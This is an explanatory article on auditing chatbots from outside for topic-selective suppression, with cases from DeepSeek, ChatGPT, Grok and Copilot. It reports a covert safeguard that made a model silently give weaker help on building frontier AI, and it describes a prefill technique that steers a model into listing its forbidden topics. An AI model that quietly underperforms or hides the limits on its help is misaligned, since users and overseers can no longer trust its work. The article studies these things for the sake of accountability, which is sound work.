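# Black-box audits for topic-selective suppression in AI systems

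## What is topic-selective suppression, and what can an outsider see of it?

Many people now look things up using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so it matters whether the answers are equally good on every subject. Topic-selective suppression is a pattern in which a system withholds, distorts or degrades its answers on particular topics while it answers comparable topics normally. For example, a chatbot might write a full biography of one politician but return an error for another who is equally famous. Vagueness about everybody would not count, because it isn't limited to particular topics.

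The definition covers outputs, whatever the reason for them. Targeted suppression is the narrower term for suppression that someone introduced on purpose, through training, instructions or a filter. Outsiders can observe a pattern, but they usually have to infer its purpose. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, which compares how 14 models describe political figures. They define censorship as deliberate, but concede in a footnote that intent is often impossible to assess and that they will use the word more loosely. "Censorship" fits best where a government requires the restriction, but companies also restrict answers for their own reasons, such as fear of a defamation suit.

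A black-box audit is a test by someone who can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training data or the internal rules. Journalists, academics and customers are nearly always in that position. They compare how the system under test, the audited model, handles the suspected topic and a control topic. The control topic is equally hard and obscure, but nobody is thought to have a reason to suppress it.

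### Hard and soft suppression

Hard suppression is an open refusal, an error message or a canned reply in place of an answer. Noels and colleagues examined DeepSeek's answers about political figures. Its answer about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese Nobel Peace laureate who died in detention in 2017, was an apology and a statement that it could not answer. They sort such replies into error refusals, where the service returns an error and no text; canned refusals, where different questions get the same reply word for word; and generated refusals, which the model writes anew.

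Soft suppression is a response that looks like an answer but omits, plays down, deflects from or falsifies the key facts. The user gets fluent text and may not notice anything wrong. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* gives examples from tests of three Chinese chatbots. Testers twice asked DeepSeek why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who documented the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. Both answers praised the independence of China's courts and omitted her name. Qwen, the chatbot of the e-commerce company Alibaba, answered falsely, dismissing reports of camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) gives an example of deflection, in which a sensitive question asked in Chinese drew a long reply about learning from history and looking to the future.

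Lower-quality help is the hardest kind of suppression to see. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, and that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) includes the paragraph, copied before Anthropic replaced it. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The critics had learned of it from the system card. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor who did not already suspect the topic would have had very little chance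 of finding it.

### Where suppression can enter

A developer can suppress a topic as early as the selection of training data. If the developer removes the texts on a subject, the model never learns it and gives thin or wrong answers in every product that uses the model, however the question is worded. To an outsider, this looks the same as ignorance that arises because the texts were scarce to begin with.

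Next, developers fine-tune the model on sample answers and on human ratings of its replies to teach it what to decline and what tone to take. Noels and colleagues assume that generated refusals mostly arise at this stage. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, such a refusal can appear on one attempt and not on the next. The tendency to refuse remains when someone downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere.

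A system prompt is a block of instructions, usually hidden, that the operator places ahead of every conversation. The operator can change it without retraining the model, so an outsider sees a sudden shift in one product on one date. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed.

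Filters sit outside the model. A word list or a second, smaller model checks the user's message or the draft answer and blocks it on a match. An input filter tends to produce an instant error or a stock sentence. An output filter can act only once there is text to check, and because chat apps display text as the model produces it, the user may see half an answer appear and then vanish. This is one of the most informative outward signs, because the model evidently produced the material and a later step removed it.

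Noels and colleagues could compare filter settings in one case, Google's Gemini. They collected one set of answers with the adjustable safety filters off and another at the default setting. The default set had far more error refusals, as expected if the filters were blocking answers. But their list of models gives a different Gemini version for each set, so the model version changed along with the filter setting.

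A service can also route a request to another model, as Fable 5's safeguards have done since the June reversal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a classifier (a program that sorts requests by topic) detects subjects such as cybersecurity or frontier AI development. The app then passes the request to an Opus model, from a less capable line, and notifies the user. The developer interface instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, states that the model still has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

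If a service doesn't tell users about routing, they would see only weaker work on one subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. On a separate test for AI agents, its pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it handled itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

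The silent safeguard that Anthropic first announced was to work by changing the prompt, by applying "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, or by adding small sets of weights. None of these methods has to produce an error, a stock phrase or a change of model name. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it had first chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target one more narrowly and release it sooner, whereas a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it.

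### Three cases from 2024 and 2025

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer" and instead returned an error and ended the chat. One news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, describes it stopping mid-reply and erasing what it had written. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the output and listed five more names with the same effect. None of them caused trouble in OpenAI's developer interface, which shows that the block was in the chat product rather than the underlying model.

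Reporters then looked for the rule behind the list. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a harassment scandal about him. Defamation seemed to connect the cases, but the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, did not trigger the block when Ars Technica tried it. *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that Jonathan Zittrain, another professor on the list, denied ever asking to be excluded.

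OpenAI acknowledged that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, and fixed the error. About the other names, it made only a general remark about protecting privacy. The evidence that a flagging tool exists is therefore the company's own statement, and the defamation theory is an inference by journalists. The newspaper also asked ChatGPT, which replied that it was not sure what had happened. A model ordinarily has no access to a filter that acts on its text afterwards, so its account of such a block is almost no evidence of the cause.

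DeepSeek's deletions became widely known two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's R1 model, in the app and on the website, would start to describe the Tiananmen massacre, then replace the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope". In later tests, Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. It named several scientists, but the whole answer disappeared when it reached the letters "Liu…". These observations do not establish that other Chinese chatbots delete text on screen. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that DeepSeek could retract its answer to a question one time and answer the same question immediately another time.

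China's 2023 rules on generative AI give DeepSeek an obvious motive for suppression, but the company did not answer Reporters Without Borders' questions about its moderation. Baidu, which makes Ernie, the third chatbot tested, did not answer either. Alibaba sent a general statement about building "governance capabilities".

In the Grok case of February 2025, outsiders could, unusually, read the rule itself. X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI let users review, contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) gives his account that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed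 it out. He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

Only xAI could check who approved what. But even if Babuschkin's version is entirely right, the case counts as targeted suppression, because a person wrote the instruction to keep certain sources out of answers. The wording of the instruction supports a claim about that employee's purpose, but not about company policy.

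### Five explanations for the same answer

With most suspicious answers, outsiders can neither read an instruction nor watch text vanish. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, citing blocked content. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok served as reference models (other models given the same prompts), and all three produced summaries.

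The screenshots are compatible with both targeted suppression and over-broad safety training. Somebody at Microsoft may have decided to block the subject. Or a model that learned to avoid graphic violence may also avoid sober reporting about violence, although nobody singled out Gaza. El Touny herself considers both a block by the developer and a reaction to distressing material.

A capability gap means a poor answer caused by a lack of knowledge or skill. In the Copilot case, a failure to load the documents is hard to rule out. Such gaps are common. Of the 156,486 responses that Noels and colleagues kept, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were hallucinations, meaning answers that did not match the person in question. When asked about the political figure Dmitry Pavlov, one model described a boxer. Some of the refusals also said only that the model did not know the person. Noels and colleagues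 are reluctant to attribute these to a capability gap, since a model that lacks knowledge could just as well have made something up, and declining may reflect extra caution about certain people.

Inherited bias is a skew that a model absorbs from its training text without anyone at the developer choosing to add it. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when asked in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when asked in traditional Chinese. This is probably because state censorship had reduced coverage of those topics in the simplified Chinese text before any developer collected it.

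Random variation can also explain a refusal. A respondent to El Touny's survey asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. ChatGPT refused, but answered when the respondent reworded the question. The new wording may have made the difference, or the second attempt may have come out differently by chance, and one try of each wording isn't enough to tell which.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A developer can put a filter on top of a model whose training data was already skewed, and the filter can also make random errors. To tell the explanations apart, an auditor needs planned comparisons across wordings, users, languages, models and versions.

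### What different levels of access show

How much an auditor can compare depends on the channel used to query the model. One such channel is an API (application programming interface), which lets software, rather than a person at a screen, send requests to the model.

| Access | What the auditor gains | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The experience of ordinary users, including deletions on screen | System prompt, filters, routing, often the exact version |
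| API | Exact control of the prompt, thousands of repeats, error codes, usually a named version | Filters and instructions on the provider's side |
| API with token probabilities | The odds the model assigned to each likely next token | The same as for an ordinary API |
| Downloadable weights | A fixed copy on the auditor's own machine, free of the provider's filters | Training data, and whatever the hosted service adds |

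Token probabilities show how close the model came to replying differently. If a reply opens with "Sorry", the auditor can see whether the model gave that word a probability of 99% or 40%, which would otherwise take many repeats to estimate. Downloadable weights would also let an auditor look inside the model, but an audit that did so would no longer be black-box.

More access to a system does not necessarily give an auditor a better view of what users get. An audit of OpenAI's API in November 2024, for example, would have missed the name filter. It is just as easy to attribute too much to a filter. Fortune found DeepSeek's restrictions far less consistent in smaller "distillations" of R1, models trained to imitate the larger one, when people ran them outside the company's service. The missing filter may not explain the whole difference, because a distillation is a different model and may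 differ for other reasons.

A single screenshot is weak evidence of suppression. It leaves out earlier turns of the conversation, account settings and the attempts that got normal answers. If refusals occurred at random at the 3.3% rate in Noels and colleagues' data, someone who asked 100 unrelated questions would have a better than 95% chance of getting at least one refusal, and people are likely to share the refusal rather than the normal answers.

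Even the label "refusal" can be wrong. In the same study, the automated grader marked one Gemini reply to a question about Michael Collins as a refusal, but the reply had only pointed out that two prominent men have that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

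## How does an auditor choose topics and measure what is withheld?

An audit can detect suppression only on the topics it includes, so many auditors start with subjects that censors have already targeted. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 political questions to Chinese and Western models. According to Forsal's *Chińskie vs. zachodnie AI*, they drew the questions from events censored on social media, reports by human-rights groups and blocked entries in the Chinese Wikipedia. A list based on past censorship is better grounded than an auditor's guess about what a model might avoid.

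The drawback of picking topics by hand is that it finds only what people already suspect. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, reports that Chinese developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and that these lists are not public. Reporters Without Borders tested around 30 topics with just over 100 prompts, which is enough to show that suppression exists but not how far it extends.

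Where no record of censorship exists, as with most Western companies, an auditor can use topics on which polls regularly find people divided, such as immigration. Noels and colleagues mention IssueBench, which covers such topics with 2.49 million realistic prompts for measuring bias in writing assistance. Opinion questions are harder to score because they have no agreed answer. A model withholds a fact if it leaves out the number of arrivals, but not if it declines to take a side on immigration. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked factual, opinion-based and normative questions about China, and an auditor looking for suppression would need to report the factual ones separately.

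An auditor can also let a program choose the topics. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes generating questions from a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Noels and colleagues started with 3,991 people whom an earlier project had selected from a database of 88,937 historical figures, using criteria such as a recent birth date and a Wikipedia article in all six official UN languages. They then kept the 2,371 with political occupations, such as politician, diplomat or activist.

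Drawing topics from a register keeps the auditor from picking, even unintentionally, the topics that gave the most striking refusals in a trial run. But most topics in a large register are unaffected, so false alarms add up. If 1% of normal topics look suppressed by chance, a run through 2,000 topics will wrongly flag about 20. The auditor therefore has to retest every flagged topic with fresh prompts before reporting it.

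### Matching the control topics

Suppose an auditor compares a model's answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown with its answers about the French Revolution. If the Tiananmen answers are worse, the model may be avoiding the subject, or it may be cautious about any recent killing of civilians. A closer control is South Korea's 1980 Gwangju uprising, where soldiers also killed pro-democracy protesters. Broad caution about state violence should make the answers about both events worse.

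The control questions also have to be as obscure as the questions on the suspected topic. To match them, the auditor can compare Wikipedia page views, or put candidate questions to several reference models and keep the pairs that they answer equally well. If the reference models get 90% of the control questions right but only 60% of the questions on the suspected topic, the auditor will find a gap of about 30 points even without suppression. If the controls are too hard, a suppressed answer on an easy topic can score the same as an honest attempt at a difficult one, hiding the suppression.

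A control topic can also fail because the model suppresses it too. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of a benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha, describes how Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States. The model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. An auditor who used American censorship as the control for Chinese censorship would therefore understate the gap between the two topics. The same could happen with Gwangju if the trigger is protest in general. It is safer to add an apolitical control from the same country, such as Chinese bridge-building. If the answers on Gwangju are also poor but those on bridges are fine, the trigger is probably the theme rather than the country.

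An event may be obscure in Chinese text because censors deleted most of what was written about it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use "censorship bias" for the bias a model inherits from censored text. Choosing control topics that are equally rare in Chinese text removes this effect from the comparison, so any remaining gap is better evidence of something the developer did. If the auditor instead chooses controls that are equally common in uncensored text, the gap measures more fully what users miss but is weaker evidence of who caused it.

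### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find refused topics without a list. Its program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, relies on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. A language model predicts each word from the text so far, so a cooperative opening makes a cooperative continuation more likely. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the auditor writes the start of the working instead.

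The crawler goes through a cycle:

1. It asks the model about a seed term, at first just "a sensitive topic", and starts the reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten terms, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
2. It translates any Chinese terms into English and discards duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers chose the cut-off with the help of 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
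3. For each new term, it has the model write six requests for help on that subject and then respond to them, this time without the prefilled list. If the model refuses in at least half of the cases, the term counts as refused.
4. It adds the refused terms to the pool, picks one at random as the next seed and starts again.

At the end, a language model groups the refused terms into topics. The audited model also ranks them by repeatedly picking the more sensitive of two.

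The separate refusal check makes the results usable as evidence, because a model that has to continue a list of forbidden topics will produce a plausible list even if no topics were ever forbidden. The threshold of three refusals in six also protects against chance. If a model refused requests at random 3.3% of the time, the overall rate in Noels and colleagues' data, fewer than one harmless term in a thousand would reach the threshold. However, the threshold also makes the crawler miss intermittent suppression. A topic that the model refuses 30% of the time would reach it only about one time in four.

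To measure how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose refusal topics were already known from its public safety-training data. The data cover 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's detailed results, though the abstract gives 31. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics recovered 77%, with fewer prompts. Both methods did well on subjects such as fraud and hateful language. The misses were mostly kinds of request rather than subjects, such as sharing a dream or asking for the assistant's recommendations.

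The crawler was therefore hardly worth using on Tulu. It was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek trained to reason. Plainly asking for a list did not reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship. Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-3.5 refused many of the same illegal activities as DeepSeek's model, but not these political subjects. At least one of the refusals was probably not due to ignorance, because the model described the Tiananmen protests in detail when the researchers started its reasoning with "I know that".

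They then tried R1-1776, which the AI search company Perplexity had retrained from DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship. Perplexity had tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship, and the crawler got the same result on the full-precision version. But the 8-bit version, which stores the model's numbers less exactly to save computing power, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company's API was running the 8-bit version, so customers were getting it. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Its test had missed the refusals because it covered a different version from the one in use.

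The main obstacle to wider use is that the auditor must be allowed to write the start of the model's answer. When Rager and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's API allowed this, but the OpenAI, Gemini and Grok APIs did not, and ordinary chat windows don't either. On the project's website, Rager and colleagues add that the crawler finds only topics that the model can put into words, so it can miss a subject that the model always refuses but never lists. The crawler also detects refusals but not soft suppression, and it does not show whether a developer intended the refusals.

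Even a successful crawl may be incomplete. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that when Rager and Bau used the technique on a later DeepSeek model, the model gave a completely different list in Chinese.

### Scoring the answers

After collecting the answers, the auditor has to decide which ones withhold something. The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as searching for "I cannot" or an error code. Noels and colleagues found canned refusals this way, by counting identical replies. Fixed rules are quick and easy to repeat, but they work only for hard suppression and can mislead even there. For example, a search for "cannot" would flag an accurate answer about press freedom that contained the words "journalists cannot". Answers about bridges would not contain that phrase, so the auditor would count more refusals on the political topic even if there were none.

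A sign that catches nearly all refusals can still mislabel many other answers. Rager and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1-70B often left its reasoning blank before it refused, and they checked this sign on 300 answers, half of them refusals. Blank reasoning had a recall of 0.96, meaning it picked up 96% of the refusals, but a precision of 0.60, meaning only 60% of the answers it picked out were refusals. An auditor who relied on it for those 300 answers would catch 144 of the 150 refusals but also mislabel 96 of the 150 other answers as refusals. Some of the mislabeled answers were short replies to harmless questions, and others were long answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

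A classifier can learn from examples to distinguish censored from uncensored writing. Ahmed and colleagues trained one on articles from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and from the Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly labelled 93% of articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of the New York Times's Chinese articles as uncensored. But this kind of classifier relies on how a text reads, so it may miss an answer that is neutral in tone but leaves out the number of deaths.

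Many recent audits use a language model to label each answer, giving it the question, the answer and a set of instructions. This method scales to hundreds of thousands of answers and can handle refusals in any phrasing, but the labels depend heavily on the instructions. Ozerov counts an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably or sides with its authority. This is a reasonable measure of political slant but not of withholding, because an answer can agree with an official position and be complete and true.

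A checklist comes closest to measuring what an answer leaves out. Before reading any answers, the auditor uses independent sources to list the facts that a full answer must contain. People or a judge model then mark each fact as present, absent or contradicted. This replaces the vague question of whether an answer is evasive with several narrow ones that two people are likely to answer the same way.

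Suppose police in a port city shot at striking dockers in 1987, and the audited model comes from a company in that country. The control is a police shooting of striking miners elsewhere, and reference models describe both events equally well. The auditor asks about each event ten times and counts how many answers include each fact.

| Fact on the checklist | Dockers (suspected) | Miners (control) |
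|---|---|---|
| When and where it happened | 10 | 10 |
| What the strikers wanted | 9 | 8 |
| Police fired on the crowd | 2 | 9 |
| How many people died | 1 | 7 |
| An inquiry blamed the police | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 50 | 22 (44%) | 40 (80%) |

The overall gap is 36 points, and all of it comes from the three facts about the shooting. The model mentioned those facts 3 times out of 30 for the dockers and 22 out of 30 for the miners. It mentioned the two background facts 19 times out of 20 for the dockers and 18 out of 20 for the miners. A model that simply knew little about the dockers' strike would probably have been vague about the demands as well.

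The total also depends on how the auditor draws up the list. If the list has nine background facts and one about the shooting, an answer that omits only the shooting would score 90%. A short answer has room for fewer facts, so the prompt should ask for the same length each time. If an answer claims that nobody died, the auditor should count that separately as a falsehood, because it leaves the user with a wrong belief rather than just missing information.

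### When the judge is wrong

A judge that makes errors at the same rates across topics and languages will distort the measured rates but is unlikely to create a large difference between them. Errors that vary with the topic or language can create one. Suppose a model refuses exactly 5% of questions in both English and Arabic. The judge catches 95% of the refusals in each language, but it wrongly labels 1% of normal English answers and 10% of normal Arabic answers as refusals. The measured refusal rate will be 5.7% in English and about 14.3% in Arabic, a difference caused entirely by the judge's errors.

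The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers, with separate samples for each language and type of topic. They should read the language well, and should not know which model wrote the answer or what the judge decided. The sample must include answers that the judge passed as normal, since checking only the flagged ones would never reveal the refusals that it missed. With these labels the auditor can estimate both kinds of error and correct the rate:

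true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Arabic this gives (14.25 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), which is 5%, the true figure. In practice the correction is less exact because the error rates are estimates. If people check 100 normal Arabic answers and find ten false alarms, the real false-alarm rate could easily be between about 5% and 17%. That uncertainty is larger than the refusal rate the auditor is trying to measure, so the audit would need a much bigger sample or a better judge.

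Some auditors try to measure bias without a judge. LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, a press release for the company's own benchmark, describes splitting answers into individual claims and measuring where Chinese and Western models agree. According to the company, the neutral point then comes from the data rather than from anyone's definition. But that point depends on which models are included, and adding more Chinese ones could move it. The method also measures distance between models rather than accuracy, so when one account is true and the other false, the midpoint between them is not usefully neutral.

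### Omission in descriptions of political figures

Noels and colleagues made the main large-scale attempt to measure omission, studying models from Western countries, China and Russia. They analysed replies to "Tell me about", followed by a political figure's name, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. A judge model compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia page and classified it as a broad match, a mismatch or a refusal. The researchers dropped the mismatches because they were too unreliable to analyse further.

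Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the remaining replies against three lists of norms: the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a set of international crimes such as genocide. For each norm, it recorded whether the reply presented the person as having advanced it, harmed it, both or neither. Noels and colleagues used the tested models' own replies, rather than a human-written list, to determine which norms a description of each person should cover. If a large enough share of the models mention accusations of genocide when describing Stalin, leaving them out counts as an omission.

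An auditor who relies on consensus can score thousands of people without researching each one, but will miss any fact that every model leaves out. If most of the models share an error, the one that gets it right may look like the outlier. Gemini counts as two of the 14 models, so patterns specific to Google's models may count double, and a Google model also did the scoring.

Dropping the mismatches may also lead Noels and colleagues to undercount the most misleading kind of soft suppression. They reason that a provider is unlikely to steer a model into making things up. But Forsal reports that in Pan and Xu's tests a model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate, as a "Japanese scientist". Noels and colleagues' procedure would most likely discard such an answer as a hallucination, even though the user learns nothing about Liu from it, whatever caused it.

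There was some suppression across the board, but it mostly followed the provider's home audience. For some providers, suppression rates were much higher for political figures from their own country than for foreign ones. A capability gap is unlikely to explain this, since a model should know its home country's politicians at least as well as anyone else's. Models also tended either to refuse or to omit information, and rarely did much of both. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore miss suppression in models that mostly omit information.

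The rates also varied widely between languages, which may be partly due to the set-up. Noels and colleagues prompted each model only in whichever of the six languages it supports, so the averages for different languages may cover different groups of models. Comparing one model's rates across languages avoids this problem.

### The Aleph Alpha benchmark

On September 28, 2026, Aleph Alpha published a larger set of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. According to Jarvis AI, an automated judge classified each answer as balanced, repeating the Communist Party's position, evasive or a refusal. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. The Chinese models' answers were mostly balanced on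 general questions unrelated to China, which served as a kind of control.

Aleph Alpha competes with the developers it tested, so it has a commercial interest in these results. cash.ch's *Aleph Alpha* describes the company as a supplier of "sovereign" AI to European governments and industry, with its own language model, and reports that the Canadian developer Cohere is in effect taking it over. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha released its method and sample answers, so others can check at least part of the work.

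The scores depend heavily on what counts as balanced, as the non-Chinese models show. Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 70%, a 22-point difference that is nearly as wide as the whole range among the Chinese models. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic follows Beijing's line, so the judge presumably marked down some answers for being clumsy, cautious or one-sided in other ways. Still, the best Chinese model scored 29 points below Claude, a gap that seems too large to attribute to the judge's standard alone.

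On the benchmark, 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model by the American chipmaker Nvidia, also contained the party's position. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 of the 9.3 million training examples, which Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models. If this explanation is right, the model inherited the bias, and a high score on such a benchmark does not show that the developer wanted it. This is Aleph Alpha's interpretation, however, and testing it would require retraining the model without those examples.

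Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that Nous Research, an American lab, found propaganda in 22% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B. That is far lower than the share of unbalanced answers Aleph Alpha found for any Chinese model, but the two tests used different models, questions and definitions. An evasive answer, for example, is unbalanced but may contain no propaganda. Nous Research was also promoting a retrained version of the model, which it said had cut the figure to 1%. Two other companies that publish modified Qwen models released measurements in October 2026, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication of either by November 1.

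## Does the model react to the topic or to the wording?

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a flyer criticising the king of Thailand. The trigger may be Thailand, monarchs, protest material of any kind, or the wording of the request. Two tests help to separate these possibilities. In paraphrase testing, the auditor keeps the topic and changes the wording. In substitution testing, the auditor keeps the wording and changes the person, country or event named, which gives matched prompts that differ only in the feature being tested.

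Neither test is enough alone. A model that refuses twenty different requests about the Thai king might refuse to criticise any king. A model that refuses one request about him but accepts the same request about King Charles might be reacting to an odd combination of words that few users would type. It is therefore best to put every wording to the model with every name. If the original request was refused, the other answers point to different triggers:

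| Other wordings, same king | Same wording, other leaders | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Answered | The topic |
| Refused | Refused | The kind of request, such as any protest flyer |
| Answered | Refused | Something in that one wording |
| Answered | Answered | This name in this wording, or chance |

Even the result in the first row shows only what triggers the avoidance, not its cause. Either inherited bias or a deliberate rule can make a model avoid a topic however the prompt is worded.

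Paraphrases should differ not only in synonyms but also in length, politeness, sentence order and how firmly they demand an answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compares prompts that insist on an answer with prompts that leave the model more room. On a task about offensiveness, several models refused more often when the prompt did not force a response, with refusal rates of 61% for Llama2-7B and 40% for Gemma2-9B. On a test of logical inference, the wording made almost no difference. These are older models, but this difference between tasks is a reason to measure the effect of wording separately for each kind of task.

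### Refusals triggered by a single word

The block on "David Mayer" in ChatGPT affected anyone who had that name, because the filter matched a string of letters. An auditor can check for such a filter by using a name in a harmless task, such as checking the spelling of "Liu Xiaobo bought some bread", and then asking about the Nobel laureate without naming him. If the model refuses the spelling task but answers the question, the name is the trigger. If it checks the spelling but refuses the question, it is reacting to the subject. Misspelling the name is also useful, since a simple word filter will miss it but a language model will usually still recognise the person.

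However, a refusal of the spelling task doesn't prove that there is a word list. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models also had trouble distinguishing the use of a sensitive term from a mention of it.

Sometimes the refusal suggests what to substitute. As an example of a generated refusal, Noels and colleagues give a reply that the model can't talk about "political figures like Edward Snowden". If the model were really following that rule, it would also refuse to discuss other political figures, which an auditor can easily check by asking about some.

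### Why 200 answers can be worth 31

Since answers vary by chance, auditors usually ask each question several times. Repeats measure how often a model refuses one particular wording, but they provide little evidence about other wordings. A model that has refused a prompt nine times in a row will probably refuse it again, so a tenth try adds little information.

The within-paraphrase correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how much more alike the answers to one paraphrase are than answers to different paraphrases. At 0, repeats are as informative as new wordings. At 1, every repeat gives the same result and adds nothing. If an auditor collects n answers in total, with m answers to each paraphrase, the number of independent answers they are worth is:

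n/(1+(m−1)ρ)

Suppose an audit collects 10 answers to each of 20 paraphrases, and answers to the same paraphrase have a correlation of 0.6. The 200 answers then provide about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 31 independent ones.

Correlation between answers can change the conclusion. Suppose a model refuses 65% of the requests about one topic and 50% of those about its control, with 200 answers for each. If all the answers were independent, a 15-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If they were so correlated that each set of 200 was equivalent to only 31 independent answers, the gap could easily be noise.

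Repeating each paraphrase more often barely helps. At the same correlation, 20 paraphrases can never be worth more than about 33 independent answers, even if the auditor asks each one a thousand times. Spreading the same 200 answers over 100 paraphrases, two for each, makes them worth 125 independent answers. The correlation of 0.6 is only an example, and an auditor should estimate the actual value from the answers.

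Even two hundred varied questions about the Thai king can't support a claim about how a model treats monarchs or repressive governments in general. For that, the auditor also needs to ask about other monarchs and governments.

### Separating the topic from the request

Political prompts often ask for something that a cautious model might refuse on any subject. One prompt in Yadav and colleagues' dataset asks for a plan for American protesters to regroup after their leaders are arrested. A model that refuses could be avoiding the political topic or what it sees as a risk of unrest.

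Yadav and colleagues tried to separate the effect of topic from that of wording by removing the request and keeping the topic. Their dataset has 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half come from tweets that X removed for breaking its rules or withheld at a government's request. For the other half, a language model took a public list of prompts that are sensitive in China and adapted them to six countries. The researchers extracted the topics from each prompt and inserted them into the neutral question "Can you answer questions about…?" They considered this question harmless whatever the topic, so they counted any refusal as censorship.

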